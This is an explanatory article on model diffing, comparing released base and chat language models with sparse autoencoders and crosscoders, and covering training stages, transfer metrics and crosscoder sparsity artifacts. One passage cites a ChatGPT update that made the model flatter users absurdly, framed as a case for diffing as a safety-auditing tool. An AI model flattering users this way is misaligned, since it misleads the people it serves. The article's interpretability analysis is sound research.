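# Comparing a released base model with its chat model when no training checkpoints are available

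## Base models, chat models and the missing checkpoints between them

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people as an assistant. Developers first train a base model, which continues general text, and then train it further until it behaves like an assistant. Many companies publish the weights of both models (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) but nothing from the training in between. Researchers who want to know what chat training does inside a model then look for internal differences between the two and infer from them what the training did. How much they can infer this way is an open question, because the two published models leave out most of what happened during training.

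### From base model to chat model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open Llama 3 family, divides the models' development into pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, which was 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model. The resulting base model has learned a good deal about language and the world, but it does not yet follow instructions. If a user types a question, it may respond with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

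Post-training is everything that turns this base model into the chat model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example conversations and train the model to reproduce the assistant's replies, still by next-token prediction. The conversations contain template tokens, special tokens that mark where a user's or the model's turn begins or ends. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), base models in Google's Gemma 3 family end a text with an end-of-text marker, while the chat models use an end-of-turn marker.

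SFT only supplies answers to copy. Later stages use judgments about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning (RL) from human preferences, which Google describes for the first Gemma models in *Gemma* (2024), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function $r$ to their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model that Google used, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

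$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

so a wider gap in reward means a more lopsided preference. The model then writes answers of its own, the reward function scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward function. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes its use in OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Twenty outside models and intermediate versions of OLMo 2 wrote the candidate answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average grade became the preferred one, and the developers drew the rejected one from the rest. A final RL stage used rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether a math answer is correct.

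Post-training recipes differ between developers. Meta ran several rounds of SFT and DPO on Llama 3 and avoided more complex RL algorithms, which it considered less stable. Pretraining and post-training have also become harder to separate, because many developers now insert a midtraining phase between them. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining data often include text formatted as instructions and replies. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a 100-billion-token midtraining mix for the successor to OLMo 2, in which they included instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, labels the weights of Qwen3.5-9B-Base "pre-trained only" on the model card, but adds that training covered the chat template's control tokens so that users can fine-tune efficiently.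 A base model has therefore often been trained on chat-like text already, and comparing it with its chat model captures only what changed afterwards.

### Endpoint pairs and checkpoints

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and a developer can save a copy of them, called a checkpoint, after any step. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens. It also provides the data in the order it was used in training, so a researcher can identify the exact text a model had been trained on by each checkpoint. However, Pythia covers only pretraining and has no chat model.

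Most of the well-known open models are released instead as a base model and a chat model, with no checkpoints from between them. Meta lists every size of Llama 3 this way. The practice continues in 2026, when *PACUTE* (2026), a benchmark for Filipino, lists four Gemma 4 models, each in a base and a chat version. Sometimes the base model isn't released either, as Ettinger and colleagues point out for Qwen 3 32B. They argue that developers should open up the whole training process, not just the final model, and they released intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3 from every stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another release with checkpoints from every major stage.

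The table compares some of these releases. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) gives the step numbers for OLMo 2, and Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the stages of Apertus, an open Swiss model.

| Model | Public weights up to the base model | Public weights after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | base model | final chat model |
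| Gemma 3 12B | base model | final chat model |
| Qwen3 8B | base model | final chat model |
| Pythia | 154 checkpoints per model | none |
| OLMo 2 7B | many checkpoints, up to step 928,646 | after SFT, after DPO, steps 60 to 360 of the final run, final chat model |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | base model | after SFT, after RL, after DPO, final chat model |

Checkpoints saved between training stages can show which stage caused a change, as in a study by Laubrock. The study asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. On average, the post-trained versions were worse at telling the two apart. In two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Gemma 3 and Qwen3 had no intermediate checkpoints, so the study could measure only the total effect of post-training.

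Intermediate checkpoints are available for some chat models built on Llama or Mistral bases. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute built on Llama 3.1 8B, and Zephyr, which Hugging Face built on Mistral 7B. Both come with weights saved after SFT. But Meta may have trained its own chat model differently from how the Allen Institute trained Tülu 3, even though both started from a Llama base.

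### What researchers compare

A transformer, the design behind all these models, carries one vector per token from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u_\ell$$

Here $u_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ computes from this token's vector and, through attention, from the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model used in much of the comparison work, the vector has 2,304 entries. A researcher runs the same text through the base and chat models and stores both vectors at the same layer and token. Because the chat model started from the base model's weights, the entries of the two vectors roughly correspond. Laubrock could feed the output of one checkpoint's lower layers into another's upper layers without an adapter.

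A single entry of the vector rarely means much on its own. The working assumption is that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction, which is a particular combination of entries, and that the vector extends further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. A second assumption, called superposition, is that a model can use many more directions than the vector has entries, as long as only a few are active at once. For example, a vector with two entries can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. These directions interfere with one another a little, but when only one is active, it is easy to tell which.

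A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering these directions. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations $h$ from a large dictionary of vectors $d_1, \dots, d_D$:

$$f_j(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot h + b_j), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, with an activation strength $f_j$ and a decoder vector $d_j$. The training loss, here in the form that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, reduce to for one layer of one model, has two parts:

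$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(h)\, \lVert d_j \rVert$$

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction. The sum, an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$, penalizes activation and so pushes most of the $f_j$ to zero. The L0 is the number of latents that stay above zero on a token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, aimed for an L0 of 100 when they trained crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that covers two models at once. The reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$, is what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and it can contain information the model uses. To find out what a latent represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it, which reveal a clear concept for many latents but not for many others.

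An internal difference may or may not matter for what the model writes. To check, researchers compare next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible next tokens, and the chat model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Someone feeds the base model's activations into the chat model's upper layers and gets 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence of this hybrid from the chat model is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. Adding a few of the chat model's latents to the activations moves the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and the divergence drops to about 0.04. Those latents have closed roughly nine tenths of the gap. Equal distributions give zero. (The order matters: with $P$ and $Q$ swapped, the first figure would be 0.37.)

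### Why fine-tuning looked tractable

Researchers call this kind of work model diffing. The name comes from software, where a programmer reviews a "diff" of the lines that changed instead of rereading the whole program. As far as Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic know, the idea came from OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. It was meant for safety auditing, so that a reviewer could concentrate on how a new model differs from one already deployed. Chris Olah, a member of that team and a coauthor of Anthropic's account, pitched the idea again at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019.

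The main argument for starting with chat training is that understanding its changes should be easier than reverse-engineering the whole model. Minder and colleagues expect fine-tuning to make changes of limited scope, because it takes far less compute than pretraining, which has already put general knowledge and circuitry in place. Many problems also start in fine-tuning. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post on the same project, opens with an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users absurdly and asks whether model diffing could have caught it. According to a footnote, though, base models probably show such behaviors too, and fine-tuning likely changes how often they appear and what triggers them.

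The argument that post-training makes few changes because it uses little compute is stronger for some models than for others. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. The team then continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took about a ninth as many GPU-days as the initial pretraining phase. Low compute is a reason to expect few changes, but it doesn't guarantee them.

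### Four premises

Some statements about a base model and its chat model need no further assumptions. For example, anyone can run both Gemma models on the same prompt and report that one refuses and the other does not. Inferring what chat training did inside the model, and in what order, requires using the two released models in place of the unreleased checkpoints between them. This requires four premises, and different conclusions depend on different ones.

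Any claim that a chat model contains something its base model lacks relies on the measurement premise, which is that a method's labels reflect the models and not the method. A tool that sorts latents into "both models" and "chat model only" is trained with its own loss, which can affect the labels. Minder and colleagues found that an L1 penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has it as well.

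Even if the labels are right, a difference could be a feature that was already in the base model and now responds to other texts. Minder and colleagues list it as a significant limitation that crosscoders cannot tell this apart from a feature that chat training created. Laubrock draws a related distinction between what a model represents and how it reads that out into an answer. The novelty premise is that the difference is something the base model did not have. This premise matters to someone who writes that chat training "taught" the model a concept or "built" a mechanism, and much less to someone who only reports that the two models differ.

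The chat model must also be trained from this base model, by a process that would give a similar result if repeated. File names don't always show which base a chat model came from. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, had to choose between two public 7B bases of InternLM2. The SFT model comes from one of them, and the other has had additional pretraining, so a researcher who picks the wrong one will count pretraining as part of the difference. The SFT release of SmolLM2 is listed as trained from an 8k-context model that is not the published base.

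A chat model may also have learned from models other than its base. Google trained the Gemma 3 chat models partly by distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), and then by RL with methods that average weights. The small Qwen3 models also learned from larger ones, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process used for the flagship models. A difference between such a chat model and its base may come largely from the teacher. A base model and its chat model also represent only one training run, whereas Pythia models exist in nine runs with different random seeds, which *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses to check how robust its results are. Any claim that post-training caused a difference therefore depends on the premise that the chat model was trained from the released base, and a claim that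 this kind of training usually causes that difference depends on it even more.

The history premise is that the net difference reveals the path. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights after step $t$ of post-training, with $\theta_0$ the base model and $\theta_T$ the chat model. Then

$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

and everything between the ends cancels. A latent whose strength rose from 0 to 1 looks the same at the endpoints as one that went from 0 to 5 and back down to 1. Claims about which stage produced a change, which of two mechanisms formed first, or whether something came and went all need this premise. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studies the order in which skills emerge in pretraining, used only models with fairly dense checkpoints for that reason, and took about 20 from each. If a developer averages the weights of several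 runs, there is not even a single path to recover. Olmo 3 32B went through midtraining as two parallel runs that the team then merged.

Checkpoints shorten the gaps between models but do not close them. For example, the whole DPO stage lies between the SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 7B.

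## Whether an autoencoder trained on one model works on the other

A simple way to compare a base model with its chat model is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one and use it on the other. Researchers say that an SAE trained on the base model transfers if it also reconstructs the chat model's activations well. SAEs usually transfer, but this doesn't show that chat training changed little inside the model, mainly because the standard scores can stay high when quite a lot has changed.

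### How researchers measure transfer

To test a base model's SAE on the chat model, a researcher splices the SAE into the chat model at some layer. As the model processes text, the SAE reconstructs each token's residual stream vector $h$ at that layer, and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ replaces $h$ in the input to the remaining layers. The researcher then measures how much worse the model predicts the text.

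The measure of prediction is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss rises by 0.10, that probability has fallen by about 10% on (geometric) average. Researchers often convert the increase into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

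Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace them (zero ablation). A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. A negative score means that the reconstruction raises the loss more than zero ablation does.

Explained variance ignores the model's predictions and looks only at the activations:

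$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An SAE that always outputs the average scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report one minus this quantity, the fraction of variance unexplained. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, divide by $\lVert h \rVert^2$ instead, without subtracting the average, which can make a big difference. If a one-dimensional activation is 9 on one token and 11 on the next, an SAE that always outputs 10 explains none of the variance by the first formula and 99% by the second. Percentages from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

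The third metric is L0, the average number of latents active per token. An SAE can often reconstruct activations better by using more latents, so a good reconstruction score is weaker evidence that the SAE transfers if L0 is much higher than on the model it was trained on.

### The first test on chat models

In July 2024 Kissane and colleagues tested transfer between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For each pair they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, at the same middle layer, using text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. They then evaluated both SAEs on both models with 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the same kind of text. The table gives their results on the chat models.

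| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | base model | 126 | 0.10 | 98.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | chat model | 27 | 0.43 | 95.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | base model | 18 | 0.24 | 97.6% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | chat model | 60 | 0.06 | 99.4% | 79.1% |
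| Gemma v1 2B IT | base model | 219 | 6.99 | 25.3% | −1,499% |

On Mistral, the base model's SAE recovers almost exactly as much loss on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, but it explains noticeably less of the variance and uses more latents. Transfer from chat to base works less well. When Kissane and colleagues spliced the chat model's SAE into the base model, it recovered 96.8% of the loss and explained 52.6% of the variance, against 98.7% and 68.1% for the base model's own SAE. The loss recovered fell by only about two points, even though the loss increase more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.28.

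For Qwen, the base model's SAE damages the chat model's predictions less than the chat model's own SAE does, but it explains 17 percentage points less of the variance. So the two measures can even rank the SAEs in opposite order.

These figures all exclude a small number of tokens. SAEs trained on one model failed badly on the other model's unusually long activation vectors, and Kissane and colleagues removed these before computing the scores. For Mistral, they dropped every vector longer than 200, about three times the average length after scaling. This removed about 0.2% of the activations, mostly at newlines and the marker that begins a text. In Qwen's base model, every outlier was a beginning-of-text marker. The chat model had over three times as many outliers, and 71% of them were other tokens within the first ten positions. The filter therefore removed a difference between the two Qwen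 models.

Because chat models are meant for conversation rather than text like the Pile, the team also had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, then measured its loss on those answers with each SAE spliced in. The results were again close, with the base model's SAE raising the loss by 0.33 and the chat model's by 0.30. Both increases are large compared with the chat model's normal loss of 0.16 on its own answers, but neither SAE had been trained on conversations.

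### The failure on Gemma, and a cheap repair

Transfer failed on the first Gemma 2B. The base model's SAE raised the chat model's loss on Pile text from 3.13 to 10.12. On the chat model's own answers, it did worse than zero ablation, with a loss recovered of −54%. The chat model's SAE activated 6,928 of its 32,768 latents per token on the base model. All of these figures already exclude outliers.

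Kissane and colleagues attribute this failure to the weights, which differ far more between the base and chat versions of this Gemma model than between the base and fine-tuned versions of other models. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a single failure and leaves open what in Gemma's chat training changed the weights so much. Later results on Gemma 2 show that the failure does not extend to the whole Gemma family.

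To fix the outlier problem, the team trained Mistral's base SAE further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. With the outliers left in, the original base SAE explained 32.2% of the variance in the chat model. After the extra training it explained 65.4%, close to the 69.4% explained by the chat model's own SAE, and used fewer active latents (86 against 101). Qwen's base SAE recovered similarly after training on 2.5 million activations. The team did not try the fix on Gemma, where it was most needed.

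They also did not check whether the latents of the repaired SAE were still easy to interpret. A later study, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), gives a reason to check. It follows models trained over several generations on model-generated text. An SAE from before this training fit each later generation worse, and fine-tuning the SAE removed most of the reconstruction gap. But in one of the two model families, the few most informative latents remained worse at predicting properties of the text, even though the full set of latents did not. The information was still in the SAE but spread over more latents, which makes it harder to find a concept by looking at one latent. In the other family, Gemma, fine-tuning mostly repaired this too. The study used only one training run per family.

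### Transfer to a math model and a coding model

Kutsyk and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the test to models fine-tuned for particular skills. They took SAEs that others had trained on Mistral-7B and the first Gemma 2B and applied them to MetaMath, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on math problems, and to a version of Gemma fine-tuned on Python code. The Python model was built from Gemma's chat model, so two rounds of fine-tuning separated it from the base.

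The Mistral SAE transferred much better than the Gemma SAE. The Mistral SAE raised the loss by 0.15 in the base model and 0.16 in the math model, while explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58. The Gemma SAE raised the loss by 0.51 in the base model and 4.21 in the coding model, while explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27. Almost half of the Gemma SAE's latents never activated on the base model in a sample of 256,000 tokens, but nearly all of those activated weakly in the coding model.

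Kutsyk and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome without using an SAE. They ran the same text through each base model and its fine-tuned version and measured the cosine similarity of the activations (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles). The average was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. This takes much less compute than a full transfer test and is probably worth doing first, but two pairs are too few to establish a threshold.

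The researchers also recorded the activations of about 1,000 individual latents over the same tokens in both models and computed each latent's correlation between the two. A high correlation suggests that the latent still responds to the same things. The average was 0.96 on Mistral and 0.39 on Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma latents were above 0.8, so some may have kept their meaning even though the SAE could no longer reconstruct the model's activations. The researchers acknowledge that this tenth could be noise.

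A second comparison, of how each latent directly affects the output probabilities, gave 0.95 even on Gemma. In a correction to their post, they explain that this number mostly reflects how little the model's final output matrix changed. They used the same latent direction for both models, without checking that the feature still pointed that way in the fine-tuned one. All of these tests also used the SAEs' original training text, which did not focus on math or code, so they provide little evidence of how the SAEs perform on the tasks the models had been fine-tuned for.

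### The Scope releases

Several teams have since published large collections of SAEs for popular open models, most with "Scope" in the name. Two of these teams tested their SAEs trained on base models directly on chat models.

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released over 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 in August 2024, nearly all trained on base models. They also trained some on the 9B chat model, at three layers. They sampled 1,024 answers from that chat model and tested both kinds of SAE on them by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The base SAEs increased the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did, but they left more variance unexplained, the same gap seen with Mistral and Qwen. The team hypothesizes that fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" base-model features and also adds some new chat features that have little effect on next-token prediction. The new features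 would then lower the base SAEs' explained variance without raising the loss much.

If a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model leaves more variance unexplained on the chat model, chat training may have added new features. It may instead have slightly changed the directions of many existing features, or added the same constant vector to every activation. Transfer scores can't distinguish these explanations because each would increase the unexplained variance.

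In October 2024, He and colleagues published 256 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the 64 that read the residual stream, two for each of the 32 layers, on 4,000 real conversations fed to the chat model. They found no significant drop in quality except at the last layer. One SAE at a middle layer increased the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. They warn against concluding that the SAE fits the chat model better, since the chat tasks may be more robust to reconstruction errors. They had no SAE trained on the chat model to compare with.

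*DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same problem near the end of the network in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. SAEs from the base model and from the instruction-tuned model had almost the same effect on the instruction-tuned model at five of the six layers tested. At the deepest, layer 27, the base SAE did clearly more damage, above all on the model's own answers. The deepest layers are closest to the output, so it makes sense that training a model to answer differently would change them most. Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers, so they could not have seen this.

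Later releases put transfer to practical use. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, base and chat. McDougall and colleagues made the chat SAEs by fine-tuning the base SAEs on the chat models' answers to public collections of user prompts. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the chat SAEs as tools for analyzing chatbot behavior. Because each chat latent began as a particular base latent, a researcher can compare the two directly, though latents with the same number may no longer have the same meaning. McDougall and colleagues cite Kissane's team for the claim that this method preserves interpretability, but that team had listed interpretability among the things it did not evaluate.

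The newest Scope collection for standard chat models is the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026), which covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team trained the SAEs on the base model for six of them and on the chat model for Qwen3.5-27B. Before training, they filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which they found most often at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the Qwen team doesn't specify the exact cutoff, and that both Gemma releases and Llama Scope exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. All of these releases therefore leave out some of the activations on which the first transfer test failed.

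In June 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced SAEs trained directly on Qwen3's chat models rather than the base models, on the grounds that people mostly use the chat models.

### Why "it transfers" does not mean "little changed"

Kissane and colleagues took their results as suggestive evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. That's fair for averages on ordinary text. Concluding that chat training changed little of importance goes further, and has several problems.

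Loss recovered compares the SAE with a very weak baseline. With its activations set to zero, Mistral's loss is 10.37. That is $\ln 32{,}000$, the loss of a model that gives all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Almost anything beats that. On Pile text, Mistral's base model has a loss of 1.51 and its chat model 1.70. Suppose someone replaced the entire base model with the chat model and scored the result as if it were a spliced SAE:

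$$\frac{10.37 - 1.70}{10.37 - 1.51} \approx 97.9\%$$

Mistral's chat model as a whole would score 97.9% on this scale, so chat training's entire effect on average loss on this text is about two points. A score of 98.9% therefore can't show that chat training changed little. The same calculation gives 93.4% for Qwen and 90.1% for Gemma, where SAE transfer failed completely.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) shows the same weakness. It describes a single SAE shared by four unrelated model families, including Llama and Qwen3, with small adapters that translate their activations into a common space. The shared SAE raises the loss more than separate SAEs do, but it still keeps 93.8% to 98.8% of their usefulness when measured against zero activations. Kissane and colleagues called zero ablation very unrealistic and suggested asking instead how much less training compute would give a model as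 bad as the spliced one.

A base SAE may even lower the chat model's loss by erasing the effects of chat training. Base models predict web text better than chat models do, so a chat model that behaved more like its base model could have a lower loss on web text. This might be why Qwen's base SAE did better on loss than the chat model's own SAE while explaining much less variance. On the user's side of the Alpaca conversations, the base SAE lowered the chat model's loss from 4.20 to 3.69, a loss recovered of 104%. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Kissane and colleagues warn that losses on user prompts are hard to interpret because chat training doesn't train models to predict them. Still, the possibility makes a low loss weak evidence that two models are alike. The KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions would be a better measure, because a shift back toward the base model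 would increase it.

Averages can also hide large errors on rare tokens. When Kissane and colleagues put the outliers back in, the average squared error of Mistral's base SAE on the chat model rose from 1,327 to 724,350, but loss recovered fell only from 98.9% to 98.4%. Chat features could easily be just as rare. Suppose a new feature matters on one token in a thousand, and without it the right token becomes 20 times less likely there. The loss on that token rises by about 3, the average loss rises by 0.003, and loss recovered falls by about 0.03 of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. If the feature is active only at template tokens, a test on plain Pile text can't detect it at all.

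A base SAE also has no latent for a concept that only the chat model represents. When the concept appears, the SAE can leave it in the reconstruction error, which lowers explained variance, or approximate it with a combination of old latents, which may raise L0, as happened on Mistral but not on Qwen. Neither change identifies the concept. Training an SAE on the chat model doesn't fully solve this if the training text contains no conversations. Kissane's team used plain Pile text. Lieberum and colleagues used pretraining documents with chat formatting around them, and left out the tokens that open the user's turn because of their large norms. If a base SAE matches such a chat SAE, both may still lack the same features. A crosscoder can at least include latents for concepts that only the chat model represents.

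### What transfer is good for

Base SAEs can still be useful on chat models. Someone who wants to know when a chat model represents the French language, for example, only needs the latent for French to keep working, not a complete dictionary. Reusing SAEs also saves a lot of compute. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much compute to train their collection for Gemma 2 as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

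The best evidence for this kind of reuse comes from comparing single latents, such as the correlations of 0.96 on Mistral's math model. *SAEPO* (2026) reports a similar check for reinforcement learning, using an SAE trained on web text for Qwen3-1.7B-Base throughout RL on math and code without updating it. The same math and code answers went through the model before and after RL, so any change had to come from the model. Of the 1,000 latents active most often before RL, 94.3% to 97.1% were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. This supports using the SAE as a tool during training. It is much weaker evidence about what RL changed, because a rare new feature is unlikely to appear among the most frequent latents, and a latent can stay in the top 1,000 while responding to different text.

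The Qwen team also uses SAEs during post-training. *Qwen-Scope* adds a penalty on latents for particular languages during supervised fine-tuning, so that the model stops switching to Chinese in the middle of an English answer. The method works only if those latents keep their meaning while the weights change, but the SAE doesn't need a latent for everything the model learns.

For most pairs, a base SAE is a reasonable way to follow features that the base model already had, provided that the researcher first checks how similar the two models' activations are and takes care with outlier tokens and the last layers. It can then show that one of these features has become stronger, weaker or active on different text, but it can't give a full list of what chat training added.

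## Features that a crosscoder assigns to only one of the two models

A crosscoder is trained on both models at once, so unlike a base model's SAE, it can have latents for concepts that only the chat model represents. It also learns how much each latent contributes to each model, so researchers can pick out the latents that seem to belong only to the chat model. On Gemma 2 2B, though, most of the latents that the original method picked out this way represented something the base model also had. The sparsity penalty caused these false results, and a different way of enforcing sparsity avoids most of them.

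### One dictionary for two models

For each token, a crosscoder takes the activations of the base model and the chat model at the same layer and computes a single activation strength per latent from both:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + w_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j)$$

It then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate set of decoder vectors:

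$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

A crosscoder latent is active for both models or for neither, but it can add a different vector to each model's reconstruction. If the latent represents a concept that exists only in the chat model, its best decoder vector for the base model is zero, because any other vector would make the base model's reconstruction worse.

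The original training loss, from Lindsey and colleagues, is the SAE loss extended to two models:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. An alternative is to join them into one long vector and penalize its length, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}$. If the chat vector has length 1, a base vector of length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum of the lengths but only about 0.005 to the joint length. A penalty on the joint length therefore hardly affects short base vectors, while a penalty on the sum pushes them all the way to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model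 Diffing* that the joint version produces no exclusive latents. So whether a crosscoder finds exclusive latents depends partly on which penalty researchers use.

To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths (norms) of the two decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues use this version of the relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)} + 1\right)$$

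$\Delta$ compares the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, one for the base model and one for the chat model. It is 0 when only the base vector is nonzero, 0.5 when the two are equally long, and 1 when only the chat vector is nonzero. A latent is classed as base-only if $\Delta$ is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. At $\Delta = 0.9$ the base vector is one fifth as long as the chat vector, so a chat-only latent can still have a small base vector.

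Other papers use other scales and cutoffs. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses each model's share of the total decoder norm, which would give that same latent a chat share of 0.83. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits several overlapping bell curves to the scores to set the boundaries between groups, instead of using fixed cutoffs. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

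### First results on Claude and Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model. Together, these model-specific latents make up about 1% of the dictionary, which fits the idea that fine-tuning changes little. However, the researchers could not readily interpret most of them, and they cherry-picked the examples they highlighted. Some of the latents specific to the base model represented conversations unlike the ones Claude is trained to have, such as dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant.

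Nearly all of the shared latents had decoder vectors that pointed in almost the same direction in both models. For a few thousand, though, the two directions were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. There were about as many of these latents as latents exclusive to either model, so a comparison based only on vector length can miss much of the difference between the models.

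Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers could not check these results directly. Within days, Kissane and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from real chatbot conversations. It used 81 latents per token on average and explained about 78% of the variance in each model. They found the same three groups of latents, with about 225 specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model.

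The team looked at only a handful of model-specific latents. One base-specific latent seemed to be active when an assistant starts to answer, and one chat-specific latent seemed to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer. They guessed that fine-tuning might delete old representations of user–assistant conversations and replace them with new ones. But both models may instead have much the same feature, which the crosscoder split in two.

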